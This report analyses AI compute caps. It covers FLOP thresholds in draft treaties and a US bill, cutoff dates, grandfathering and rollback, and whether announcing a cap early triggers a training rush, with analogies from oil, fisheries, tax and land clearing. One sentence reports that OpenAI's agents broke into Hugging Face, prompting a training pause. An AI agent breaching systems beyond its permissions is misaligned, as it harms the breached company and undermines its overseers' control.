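# Racing to train before an announced AI compute cap takes effect

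## What a compute cap is and which dates matter

A compute cap is a rule that forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computation. Researchers and campaigners have drafted such rules since at least 2023, hoping to stop or slow the development of AI systems that nobody could control, and in September 2026 a bill containing a temporary cap reached the US Congress. A cap usually becomes public well before it takes effect, because governments have to negotiate and ratify agreements and legislatures have to vote, and the affected developers can follow all of this in the news. A company that expects a large training run to be illegal next year has a reason to do it this year. The result could be an anticipatory surge, in which developers do more large runs between the announcement of a cap and the day it takes effect (the gap period) than they would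 have done if no cap were expected.

How much a developer gains by hurrying depends on what the cap counts and on which date the rule treats as decisive.

### What the cap counts

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to fit data. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or data centre.

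An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip and the yardstick in much of this literature, can perform 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. It calculates that 16 H100s, using faster 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours.

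The bit lengths matter because they affect the FLOP count. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations only. Developers now do much of their training in 16 or 8 bits, so a lawyer could argue that a very large run contains hardly any FLOP under this definition. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by using the raw number of operations or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. They also define a training run broadly, as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first large run.

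### Why the limit falls on compute

These authors worry about capability, meaning what a model can do, and Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit it directly. But before training a new model, nobody can predict with confidence what it will be able to do, while anyone can estimate how much computation the run will use. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk. They object that tests for dangerous abilities find only the dangers that testers thought to look for.

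Chips are also easier to police than software. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC alone fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make the memory these chips need. Finding chips that are already hidden is harder. The paper estimates that satellite images reliably reveal data centres down to roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that size, a data centre starts to look like any other commercial building. This affects how low a cap can be set, because by the arithmetic above, 1,000 H100s in an unremarkable building would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days.

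Training compute also becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve what took 10²⁵ FLOP a little over two years earlier, so a fixed cap permits steadily stronger models. Miotti's draft provides for yearly reviews for this reason. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit whenever a model matches the previous best performance with less computation. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose limiting the share of a company's computation that goes into capabilities research, regardless of the size of any one run. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%.

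A cap on training compute restricts the training run, so a developer that finishes a run before the cap takes effect can keep using the model without doing anything the cap forbids. Finishing early would not help under a ban on using models with certain dangerous abilities, because that ban would apply whenever someone tested the model and found those abilities.

### Where the proposals set it

The highest proposed limit is a thousand times the lowest. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals, and two from 2025 share the highest figure, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The table adds Miotti's earlier draft and the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It takes the bill's threshold from The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The last column extends the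 H100 arithmetic and makes the optimistic assumption that a very large cluster works as efficiently as a small one.

| Proposal | Limit on a training run (FLOP) | Lower tier (FLOP) | Time to reach the limit on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 draft | 10²⁴ | 10²¹, regulated | 3 hours |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²², monitored | 3 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | 28 hours |
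| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵, as a temporary pause | none | 28 hours |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵, licensed | 117 days |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵, licensed | 117 days |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ only as an example of an "initial ceiling" that would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten class it as a strict limit, and their reading has some authority because Koopmanschap is an author of both papers.

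Existing models already far exceed the lower proposed limits. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, at 3×10²⁴ FLOP, and count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. MIRI's *Summary* of the same draft gives about 30 models above 10²⁵, the first of them GPT-4. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so any figure for 2026 is an extrapolation. Sevilla and Roldán of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four to five times a year. At that pace, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest runs would reach 10²⁷ around 2026. This is a rough guess, but it suggests that the highest proposed caps are close to the compute used in today's largest runs.

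The effect of a rush therefore depends on the level of the cap. Dozens of models already exceed 10²⁴, so a rush before a cap at that level would add larger ones. If the cap is 10²⁷, there may be very few models above it, and the rush could produce most of them.

### From rumour to binding day

Five dates matter, and they can be far apart. The first is the first rumour, when developers learn that a cap is under discussion. The second is the announcement, when a government or a legislator publicly commits to it. For a treaty, the third is signature and the fourth is entry into force, when the text becomes legally binding. The fifth is the first binding day, when the prohibition itself applies to training runs. In a treaty, the last two can coincide or be months apart.

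Even the announcement date can be unclear. Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The Standard dates the formal introduction in the House to 24 September. A rule that exempted everything trained "before the announcement" would have to specify one of those dates.

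Ratification comes between signature and entry into force, and how long it will take is hard to predict. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START arms treaty in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994. Miotti's draft treaty needs only two ratifications and takes effect 60 days after the second. A country that joins later is bound 30 days after it deposits its papers. The treaty can therefore bind countries on different dates, and a training run that is a crime in one country may remain legal in another for years.

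The draft by Scher and colleagues would bring the ban into force before the means of checking it were in place. States would have 120 days from entry into force to find their large chip clusters, move them into monitored facilities and hand over a register. During that time, inspectors would still be learning where the chips were. Adoption in stages, which MIRI thinks more plausible than going straight to the full treaty, would give developers a longer warning before the cap took effect. The United States and China would first exchange information and notify each other of major training runs, then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.

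Notice can also be very short. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to American AI chips. The rule takes effect on publication, with public comments due 60 days later, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Data centre operators already serving the affected companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule shows that one agency acting under existing law can leave almost no time between announcement and effect, although it is an export control and doesn't directly limit anyone's training runs. A treaty between rivals cannot start that quickly, but later changes to it might. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, and the change would last thirty days pending approval.

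### Grandfathering, rollback and the cutoff date

A cap also needs a rule for models that already exceed it. Grandfathering lets them stay in use if their developers trained them before a cutoff date. Rollback requires their owners to withdraw, restrict or delete them. The cutoff need not be the day the cap becomes binding. A treaty can set it on any of the dates above, including those that have passed by the time the text is signed.

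Scher and colleagues grandfather models from before entry into force, which remain usable but face a separate, lower limit on further training. They reason that many of those models are openly available for download, and no government could stop people from running them. Miotti's 2023 draft amounts to rollback, because it prohibits the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the limit and contains no exemption for older ones. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a limit below the existing maximum, but it fits Miotti's approach better than their own, because it made the naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships that they already had.

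The American bill restricts both training and deployment. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy one that was still unreleased. A developer would therefore have to finish training a model and release it before the pause began. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the new federal department could order potentially dangerous systems disconnected from the internet or made inoperative, so even a released model could still be withdrawn.

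The choice of cutoff matters a lot. Suppose two governments agree on a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, and a developer with 100,000 H100s trains a model with 2×10²⁷ FLOP. By the earlier arithmetic, the run takes 234 days.

| Date | Event | Status of the model from 1 July 2029 if this date is the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | Newspapers report talks about a cap | Forbidden |
| 1 March 2028 | The governments announce the cap | Forbidden |
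| 11 April 2028 | The developer starts the run | |
| 1 September 2028 | The governments sign the treaty | Forbidden |
| 1 December 2028 | The developer finishes the run | |
| 1 March 2029 | The treaty enters into force | Exempt |
| 1 July 2029 | The cap binds for the first time | Exempt |

Until 30 June 2029 the model is legal, because no binding rule covers it yet. After that, its legality depends on the treaty's provision for models trained before then. If the cutoff is the date of signature, the developer finished three months too late. Using about 165,000 chips instead of 100,000 would have ended the run in time, on 31 August 2028. If the cutoff is 1 March 2028, more chips would not have helped, because the run began six weeks after that date. Under a full rollback, the model would be forbidden even if the developer had finished it in 2027.

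### Where matters stand in December 2026

No international compute cap appears to be in force. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two leading AI powers reached an understanding in Shenzhen in November that humans must stay involved in major military decisions. This is the nearest they have recently come to an agreement, but it does not limit training, and neither side has explained how it will work.

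In the United States, the Trump administration has relied on a voluntary accord with large AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones from a meeting on 3 December. The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones limits how much computation a company may use. The Standard notes that an executive order also rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, so a federal cap would need a change of policy or an act of Congress.

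Developers have also made pacing proposals, including Dario Amodei at Anthropic and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman at OpenAI. The Sanders and Casar bill is the most concrete limit before any legislature in this account, and both versions are still in committee. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress convenes in January. If he does, developers will have had about four months' notice of a 10²⁵ limit before the second attempt to pass it begins.

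## The view that announcing a cap speeds up training

Announcing a cap in advance could defeat its purpose. Models exempted because they were trained before the cap will be among the last above the limit, so every developer that can finish a large run in time has an incentive to do so. When the cap takes effect, there will be more models above the limit, and probably larger ones, than if the government had waited to announce the cap until it was ready to act. Those models will stay in use, and their owners will have a strong reason to lobby against withdrawing them. If one turns out to be dangerous, the cap will have come too late to stop its training, which the announcement may have prompted.

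Economists worked out the theory behind this worry for oil and coal.

### How a future tax can raise extraction today

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn (2008), in *Public policies against global warming*, argued that climate policies which tighten over time can speed up global warming. He called this the green paradox. His starting point is that the owner of an oil field mainly decides when to sell. Oil in the ground is an investment, and it competes with the bank. If the owner extracts a barrel now, he can earn interest on the profit. If he waits, he gains whatever the price rises by in the meantime. He is indifferent between the two when

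i = Ṗ / (P − g)

where i is the interest rate, P the price of a barrel, Ṗ the rise in that price over the period and g the cost of extraction. With no extraction cost, this becomes the rule that Harold Hotelling published in 1931, under which the price rises at the rate of interest.

Suppose an oil owner can sell a barrel for $60, extraction costs $10, and interest is 5%. Selling now leaves him $50, which grows to $52.50 in a year. If he expects a price of $62.50 next year, waiting also earns him $52.50, so he has no reason to hurry. If the government then announces a tax of $10 a barrel from next year, waiting earns only $42.50, so he sells what he can this year. Other owners do the same, which lowers this year's price and raises next year's until selling now and waiting earn the same again. By then, the owners have brought some of their extraction forward.

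The same tax would have the opposite effect if it started at once. Selling now would leave $40, or $42 after a year's interest, while waiting would earn $42.50. The delay therefore causes the rush. Sinn (2015), in *The Green Paradox*, gives the general rule that owners extract earlier if the present value of a policy's reduction in the price they receive grows over time, and later if it shrinks. A compute cap with a gap period is an extreme case, since the penalty for a large run goes from zero to nearly total overnight.

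Owners don't need to be sure of the policy or its date to extract faster. Sinn compares them to a farmer who harvests in a drizzle because he expects a downpour. *Breakthrough Renewables and the Green Paradox* (van der Ploeg, 2018) models an oil monopolist who knows that a carbon-free substitute may arrive but not when, and who still depletes the reserves too fast beforehand. A promise to go easy on owners doesn't help much either. Sinn points out that no government can bind its successors, so owners will expect later governments to tighten the policy.

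The one solution Sinn sees is a binding limit on the total amount of fossil fuel the whole world may burn. A compute cap also limits quantity, but it restricts nothing until it takes effect, so developers could still rush to train between the announcement and that date. In an earlier paper, Sinn gives advice more relevant to that period, which is to act before owners have time to react.

### More now, or more harm in total

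A rush can happen without increasing the total harm. Gerlagh's *Too Much Oil* (2010), which studies the prospect of cheaper clean energy, distinguishes a weak green paradox, in which emissions rise now, from a strong one, in which the present value of all the damage also rises. Ritter and Schopf apply the weak version to the announcement of a greener policy, which is closer to the announcement of a cap.

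Gerlagh found that the paradox depends heavily on the assumptions. It appears in a simple model with a fixed stock of fuel, a constant cost of extraction and an unlimited clean substitute. If extraction costs rise as the stock shrinks, cheap clean energy can leave the most expensive fuel in the ground for good, which makes the strong version less likely. If the substitute is imperfect and its cost rises with use, both versions may disappear.

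For compute, the weak version is that training surges before the cap takes effect. The strong version is that the world ends up in more danger than if nobody had proposed a cap, which is much harder to show. A lasting cap prevents every later run above the limit, so the surge would have to do more harm than all of those runs together would have done. If harm grew in proportion to the number of large models, one year of extra training could hardly do more harm than a decade of the cap would prevent.

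But the harm might come from a single model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic analysis of rules for slowing AI, distinguishes the danger of moving to a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows from the danger of continuing to operate a model, which adds risk every month. In a rush, developers move to the more capable model sooner, and grandfathering then lets them keep operating it. Suppose some level of capability is disastrous, and developers would reach it in three years without a cap but reach it in one because of the rush. The announcement then leaves two fewer years for safety research, and the cap comes too late to prevent the disaster. If the rush falls short of that level, a lasting cap still prevents the disaster.

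An announced cap that never takes effect is the worst outcome, because developers rush to train before it and then do the later runs too. A cap that ends suddenly could be nearly as bad. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that progress after such an ending would be unusually fast if developers could catch up with where they would have been without the cap. Experience makes catching up easier. In the paper's example, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, and rushing to train before a cap would give developers that kind of practice.

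The strong version of this view is a reason to doubt caps altogether, but it holds only under fairly special conditions. Even if only the weak version holds, how a cap is announced matters, because the same cap is better without a surge in training before it takes effect.

### Expected policy also discourages investment

The main theoretical reply to Sinn is that an industry threatened with future regulation stops building. A coal plant takes decades to earn back its cost, so an investor who expects a carbon price in ten years may decide not to build one. That avoids the plant's emissions both before and after the price begins.

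Nico Bauer, Christophe McGlade and colleagues simulated both reactions together in *Divestment prevails over the green paradox when anticipating strong future climate policies*. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Coal phase-out* (2018), investors in the simulations began to leave coal power ten years before carbon pricing started, which cut emissions by 5 to 20% before the policy took effect. Some oil producers pumped faster, but this raised emissions less than the fall in coal use cut them. Anticipation raised emissions overall only when the carbon price started very low and very late, for example in 2050 or later. The researchers assumed that governments could commit years ahead to a strong policy with the same price everywhere, and that investors would believe them. Each of those assumptions would be hard to meet in an AI treaty between rivals.

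*The End of Oil* (Kellogg, 2024) found a similar result. It modelled oil demand declining to zero over 75 years, once with producers who foresee the decline and once with producers who are surprised by each further fall. Foresight reduced total extraction by 4.8%. It raised extraction substantially, by 11%, only when the model assumed both that wells pay off immediately and that all producers discount future profits at only 3% a year. The evidence from actual firms is mixed, though *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* (Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti, 2023) found that climate policies cut investment by listed companies.

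AI probably meets only one of Kellogg's two conditions. Chips go out of date within years, so the prospect of a distant cap would do little to stop a company from buying them. But AI companies surely discount the future at more than 3%, and a producer that discounts heavily already extracts almost as fast as is profitable. The closest case in Kellogg's model is shale oil, which has short-lived wells and a discount rate of 9%, and both effects are small in that case.

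Another reason to expect less disinvestment than in coal is that chip owners could still use their chips to run existing models for customers under a cap on training. This makes the cap less restrictive than a limit on the production of AI chips, which, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would probably reduce investment in chip factories.

### When hurrying pays

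No published work appears to apply the green paradox to compute caps. AI Impacts deals with the end of a cap and leaves out the months before it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) comes close in one remark, a warning that companies under a temporary pause might "frontload" the generation of data for later use. What follows is therefore an extension of Sinn's reasoning. A developer gains by hurrying if

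q(1 − d)(1 − r)V > C

Here q is the chance that the cap arrives, d is the chance that the cutoff date excludes the model even if the developer hurries, and r is the chance that governments roll back a model that met the cutoff. V is the value of having an exempt model under the cap, compared with not having one. C is the extra cost of hurrying, including more expensive chips and neglected customers, minus anything the developer gains from having its model sooner. The developer bears C whatever happens, but gets V only if the cap arrives, the model meets the cutoff, and governments don't roll it back.

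Some invented figures show how this works. Let q be 0.6, V $20 billion and C $3 billion.

| Chance that the cutoff excludes the model (d) | Chance of rollback (r) | Expected gain | Does hurrying pay at a cost of $3bn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $12bn | Yes |
| 0 | 0.5 | $6bn | Yes |
| 0 | 0.75 | $3bn | Breaks even |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $3bn | Breaks even |
| 0.8 | 0 | $2.4bn | No |

If there is no risk of a backdated cutoff, the chance of rollback must reach 0.75 to deter the developer. A vague threat to withdraw rushed models would not make rollback that likely. A backdated cutoff and a rollback threat work better together, since a 0.5 chance of each brings the developer to the same break-even point.

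The result is sensitive to V, which is also the hardest figure to estimate. If V is $5 billion, a developer that hurries only breaks even when neither threat is in place, while at $100 billion the chance of rollback would have to reach 0.95 to eliminate the gain from hurrying. With V back at $20 billion and neither threat in place, hurrying is profitable once the chance of a cap, q, exceeds 0.15, so a credible rumour could start the rush before any government announces a cap.

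### What an exempt model is worth

Without a cap, a leading model is valuable until a competitor trains a better one. A cap stops competitors from doing so, so V can be much larger than the ordinary profit from being a few months ahead.

V also depends on what rivals do. Suppose that under the cap a company would earn $30 billion as the only owner of an exempt model and $10 billion if nobody had one. The difference is the $20 billion used above. If all its rivals hurry, it earns $12 billion by hurrying too and $2 billion by staying out, so V is $10 billion. At a q of 0.6, the expected gain from hurrying is $12 billion if no rival hurries and $6 billion if they all do. Both exceed the $3 billion cost, so the company hurries whatever it expects its rivals to do. But if every company hurries, each pays $3 billion for an expected gain of only $1.2 billion compared with nobody hurrying. This is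 a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI race in general as one.

The further a model exceeds the cap, the longer its advantage lasts. At the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that Scher and colleagues cite, a legal run of 10²⁷ FLOP would match an exempt model of 2×10²⁷ in less than eight months. A model a hundred times above the limit would stay ahead for more than four years. The cap might lengthen these periods by preventing large experiments, but probably not by much. A cap at the computation used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the past innovations catalogued in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025).

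A cap far below today's frontier therefore makes existing models scarce and valuable. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and the best models used nearly 10²⁷, their owners already have something that nobody else may legally make, and they would profit from the cap without another run as long as it grandfathered those models. A new run is worth only its improvement on what they have, so for them V could be smaller than it looks. A company with nothing above the limit has more to gain from rushing, because missing the deadline could leave it behind for years. A low cap might thus make the companies just behind the leaders hurry more than the leaders do. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, which would ban later releases, the leaders would instead hurry to release whatever models they had finished, whether or not they were ready for release.

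### Where fuel and compute differ

The owner in Sinn's argument can sell a barrel now or later, but a developer cannot store an unused hour of chip time for next year. Sinn contrasts fossil fuels, which are already in the ground, with cars, which somebody has to produce, and training runs resemble cars in this respect. A developer that wants to speed up training must buy more chips, which may be impossible at short notice, or take them from other work. In the scenario Gan models, a leading developer spends half its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and the rest on customers. It could divert some of that compute to training, but it would lose revenue or do less safety work.

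Compute also grows over time, whereas a stock of fuel shrinks with use. Gan assumes that a developer's compute doubles every six months. A developer that starts a year late can then follow the same path of progress with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. The same growth makes it harder to train early. A run that would take half of next year's compute needs twice the compute the developer has today, unless it runs for longer, and the deadline limits how long it can run.

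The most serious objection to the analogy is that developers are already racing. According to Axios, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged in a 2026 petition that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". An oil owner who is waiting for better prices can sell sooner, but a company that already trains as fast as its chips allow cannot respond to an announcement by training faster. In the inequality, C is zero or negative for many of its runs, and those would happen early with or without a cap. The surge consists only of runs that would not otherwise have been worth hurrying. Developers do have some slack, however. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had paused its own model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. With a deadline approaching, a developer would lose much more by pausing like that.

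However, a developer may gain more from beating the deadline, relative to the cost, than anyone in the oil market would. An owner can sell a barrel of oil only once, but a developer can sell the use of a trained model to millions of customers for years, while the cap protects the developer from new competitors.

The view is therefore strongest when the gap period is long and the grandfathering is generous, as could easily happen with a treaty. It is much weaker for a rule that one government can impose quickly. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could already make its companies slow down with "little setup time". If such a rule gave two months' notice of a cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer that had 100,000 H100s but had not yet started a run could not reach the cap in time, because that would take 117 days.

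## The view that the cutoff should be the announcement date or earlier

An early cutoff date could remove most of the reward for hurrying. If the exemption covers only models finished before the announcement, a company that starts a run afterwards cannot qualify, however many chips it adds. In the inequality above, d, the chance that the cutoff excludes the model, rises to 1, and the expected gain from hurrying falls to zero. This holds whatever an exempt model is worth, whereas a government using a fee to deter the rush would have to guess that value.

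Some training would continue. In the earlier timetable, the model can be used legally for seven months before the cap binds, even if the cutoff excludes it. A company that expects to recover its costs in that time will still do the run. But it would have done that run without a cap too, and it has to stop using the model when the cap binds.

Fishery regulators, tax authorities and buyers of farm produce already use cutoffs of this kind.

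### Control dates in US fisheries

When American regulators consider limiting access to a fishery, boat owners have a reason to join it quickly and catch a lot, because regulators often base permits and quotas on past catches. Regulators respond by publishing a control date while they are still debating the limit. They warn that anyone who enters the fishery after that date may not keep access.

Fisheries regulators often set a control date on or before the day they publish it. A notice in the Federal Register (2023) on 1 August 2023 made that day the control date for larger boats fishing with pots in the Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands. On 21 March 2013, the National Marine Fisheries Service (2013) published a control date of 1 March for trawlers in the Western Gulf of Alaska, when it was too late to act on it. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Description of control dates for PFMC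 fisheries* (2024) includes a longer gap for one gillnet fishery, which had a control date of 23 June 2014 but no published notice until 28 October. Regulators also advised boat owners to keep records that proved when they had fished.

Regulators can set a control date before they agree on a limit. Two governments opening talks on a compute cap could do the same by declaring on the first day that models finished later may not be exempt. This declaration would be easy to make because it wouldn't commit them to anything, but developers might ignore it for the same reason. Two of the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Control date* notices illustrate the problem. Regulators gave the open-access groundfish fishery a control date of 5 November 1999, but the council was only beginning to develop the limits in 2006, when it announced a new date of 13 September. A boat owner who entered the fishery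 in 2003 had missed the first date but met the second. The notices also don't include figures for how many boats stayed away, so they show that control dates are practical but not that they work.

### Taxes that change on the day of the announcement

Announcing that capital gains tax will rise next year gives people a reason to sell assets this year. In its Budget of 30 October 2024, the UK government instead raised the main rates immediately. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2024), basic-rate taxpayers now paid 18% instead of 10%, and the rate for higher-rate taxpayers went up by four percentage points to 24%. A higher-rate taxpayer with a taxable gain of £1 million therefore owed £240,000 if he sold that day, £40,000 more than if he had sold the day before.

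An immediate rise still left a loophole. British law normally dates a sale to the day the parties sign an unconditional contract, even if they complete it much later. An owner who expected the rise could sign a contract before the Budget, perhaps with a company they controlled, and complete it later. The government closed this loophole with anti-forestalling rules, under which a sale signed on or before 30 October and completed afterwards normally counts as taking place on completion. HMRC's *Anti-forestalling measures for changes announced at 30 October 2024 Budget*, guidance from the UK tax authority, adds that some sellers who think the rules don't apply to them must make a claim and a declaration with their tax return. A developer could similarly start a token run before the cutoff and do the real training later, which is a reason to date a run by the day it ends.

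The British government also backdates new tax rules to the day it announces them. On 26 November 2025, it announced a stricter rule against tax avoidance through share exchanges, which applied to shares issued from that day, according to HMRC's *Capital Gains Tax — anti-avoidance for share exchanges and reorganisations*. The Finance Act containing the rule became law only on 18 March 2026, according to Travers Smith's *Happy New Tax Year 2026/27!*, and KPMG's *UK* (2026) confirms that the Act kept the November date. The government made an exception for companies that had already asked HMRC to clear a transaction, as long as they issued the shares within a set time.

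For almost four months, companies had to follow a rule that Parliament had not yet passed. They had good reason to, since a British government with a majority seldom loses a vote on its Budget. Developers could not be as confident about a treaty that two rival powers were still negotiating.

### Cutoff dates for deforestation

Companies that promise to stop buying soy, beef or palm oil from newly cleared land face a similar problem, because farmers can clear more land before the promise takes effect. The Accountability Framework initiative, a coalition that publishes standards for agricultural supply chains, addresses this in its *Operational Guidance on Cutoff Dates* (2023) by separating two dates. The company must fulfill its promise by the target date, and land cleared after the cutoff date is unacceptable. In the guidance's example, a company with a cutoff of December 2015 and a target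 of December 2020 has five years to fulfill its promise, but it can never count land cleared during those years as compliant. A compute cap could likewise give developers time to comply without exempting what they train in the meantime.

The guidance recommends a cutoff no later than the day the company issues its policy, since a later one increases the incentive to clear land first. It also rejects rolling cutoffs, such as a rule that counts only land cleared in the last five years. Under a rolling cutoff, a farmer who clears land today can expect an amnesty in a few years.

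The European Union's deforestation regulation has a cutoff of 31 December 2020, almost a year before the European Commission proposed the regulation in November 2021. The cutoff matched a United Nations goal of halting deforestation by 2020. The Amazon Soy Moratorium, an agreement among soy traders, instead made its cutoff later. The traders originally refused soy from land cleared after July 2006, but they later changed the date to July 2008 to match a change in Brazilian law. This gave an amnesty to farmers who had cleared forest in those two years.

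### Land clearing in Queensland

Queensland, Australia, has announced some limits on land clearing with a gap before they took effect and others without one, so the two approaches can be compared within one industry.

| Measure | Introduced or announced | In effect from | Clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetation Management Act | 8 December 1999 | 15 September 2000 | About 750,000 hectares in 1999–2000 |
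| Freeze on new applications | 16 May 2003 | Midday on the same day | 490,000 hectares in 2003–04 |
| Ban on broad-scale clearing | 2004 | End of 2006 | 78,000 hectares in 2009–10 |
| Bill to restore earlier limits | 17 March 2016 | Partly the same day, if passed | 395,000 hectares in 2015–16 |

Parliament passed the 1999 Act within two days, but the state government delayed its start while it asked the federal government for money to compensate landholders. Dixon (2000), in *Vegetation Management Amendment Bill 2000*, reports that a conservation group blamed the delay for "panic clearing", while the responsible minister said landholders were clearing as normal. The government had permit figures only for land that farmers leased from the state. It approved permits for about 605,000 hectares up to 21 December 1999 and another 431,000 in the first half of 2000. These figures suggest an acceleration,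 but they exclude the 57% of clearing that took place on freehold land, where the government had no control.

Later research supports the conservationists. *Illuminating the biophysical, political, and cultural dimensions of tree clearing* (Simmons, 2020) describes panic clearing from 1999 to 2003, as landholders tried to clear land before the arrival of rules they could not predict. Simmons also estimated statistically that the ban on broad-scale clearing increased forest cover, but that the damage from policy uncertainty cancelled most of the benefit in old-growth forest.

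In 2003 the Queensland Premier announced a halt to new applications to clear vegetation, and the bill that followed applied from midday that day. According to the explanatory notes to the Queensland Government's *Vegetation (Application for Clearing) Bill 2003* (2003), landholders would otherwise have rushed to apply. Officials continued to process applications that had arrived before midday, but applicants could not enlarge the area or extend the life of a permit. The bill made exceptions for weed control, public safety and some major projects.

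But clearing remained high. The Queensland Department of Science, Information Technology and Innovation's *Land cover change in Queensland 2015–16* (2017) reports that 490,000 hectares were cleared in 2003–04, about a third less than in 1999–2000. The freeze stopped new applications, but landholders could still use permits they already had. The much larger fall came later. According to the University of Queensland (2018), Simmons attributes much of the decline between 2006 and 2011 to drought.

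These figures therefore cannot show how much clearing the freeze prevented. The freeze did defeat a late rush for permits, because officials had to refuse almost every application that arrived after midday. A backdated compute cutoff could work the same way, but only against models it excluded.

### Whether developers would believe the date

Queensland's attempt in 2016 was less successful. Under the Queensland Parliament's *Vegetation Management (Reinstatement) and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2016* (2016), several of the new limits would have applied from 17 March, the day the government introduced the bill. But the government had no majority, and Parliament rejected the bill on 18 August, by 44 votes to 42 according to Queensland Country Life's *Palaszczuk's tree clearing laws killed off*. Landholders who had gone on clearing kept their new pasture, so the others gained nothing by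 holding back for five months. The Queensland Government (2018) reports that Parliament passed the legislation two years later, at the second attempt.

Clearing in 2015–16 was a third higher than in the previous year. The failed bill may have contributed, but 2015–16 began well before the bill was introduced, and the previous government had relaxed the rules in 2013.

A backdated cutoff thus deters a rush only if developers expect it to survive. In the inequality, d has the same effect as r, so with the earlier figures, a developer that does not fear rollback stops hurrying only if it estimates d at above 0.75. Queensland landholders in 2016 had good reason to choose a lower figure, because the state had a minority government.

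A treaty's cutoff might be no safer. If one country's companies finish several large models after the announcement, its negotiators will want a later date, and the other side may agree to one to get the treaty signed. Whether the date holds can also depend on whether developers expect it to. If they do, they train few models after it, and governments can easily keep to it. Otherwise, millions of people may be using the excluded models by the time the cap binds, and governments will be tempted to allow them. It would therefore be better for both governments to declare the date at the start of the talks and put it in their domestic law than to include it only in the final treaty.

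### How the rush can move back to the first rumour

Even a fully credible cutoff on the announcement date gives developers who hear a rumour of the cap a reason to finish training before the announcement. *Poor compliance and exemptions facilitate ongoing deforestation*, a study of land clearing in Australia, notes that the mere threat of future restrictions increased clearing in Queensland. An expert panel advised against closing loopholes in the existing rules for fear of provoking more clearing.

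The size of this earlier rush depends on how soon developers expect the announcement and how long their runs take. Suppose they hear a rumour and estimate that, if a cap is coming, there is a 10% chance each month that governments will announce it. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 H100s takes about four months, so the chance of finishing before the announcement is 0.9⁴, or 66%. With the earlier figures and no threat of rollback, the expected gain from hurrying is $7.9 billion, compared with a cost of $3 billion. If the monthly chance is 30%, the chance of finishing falls to 24% and the expected gain to $2.9 billion, slightly less than the cost. At that monthly chance, a run twice as long has a 6% chance of finishing before the announcement.

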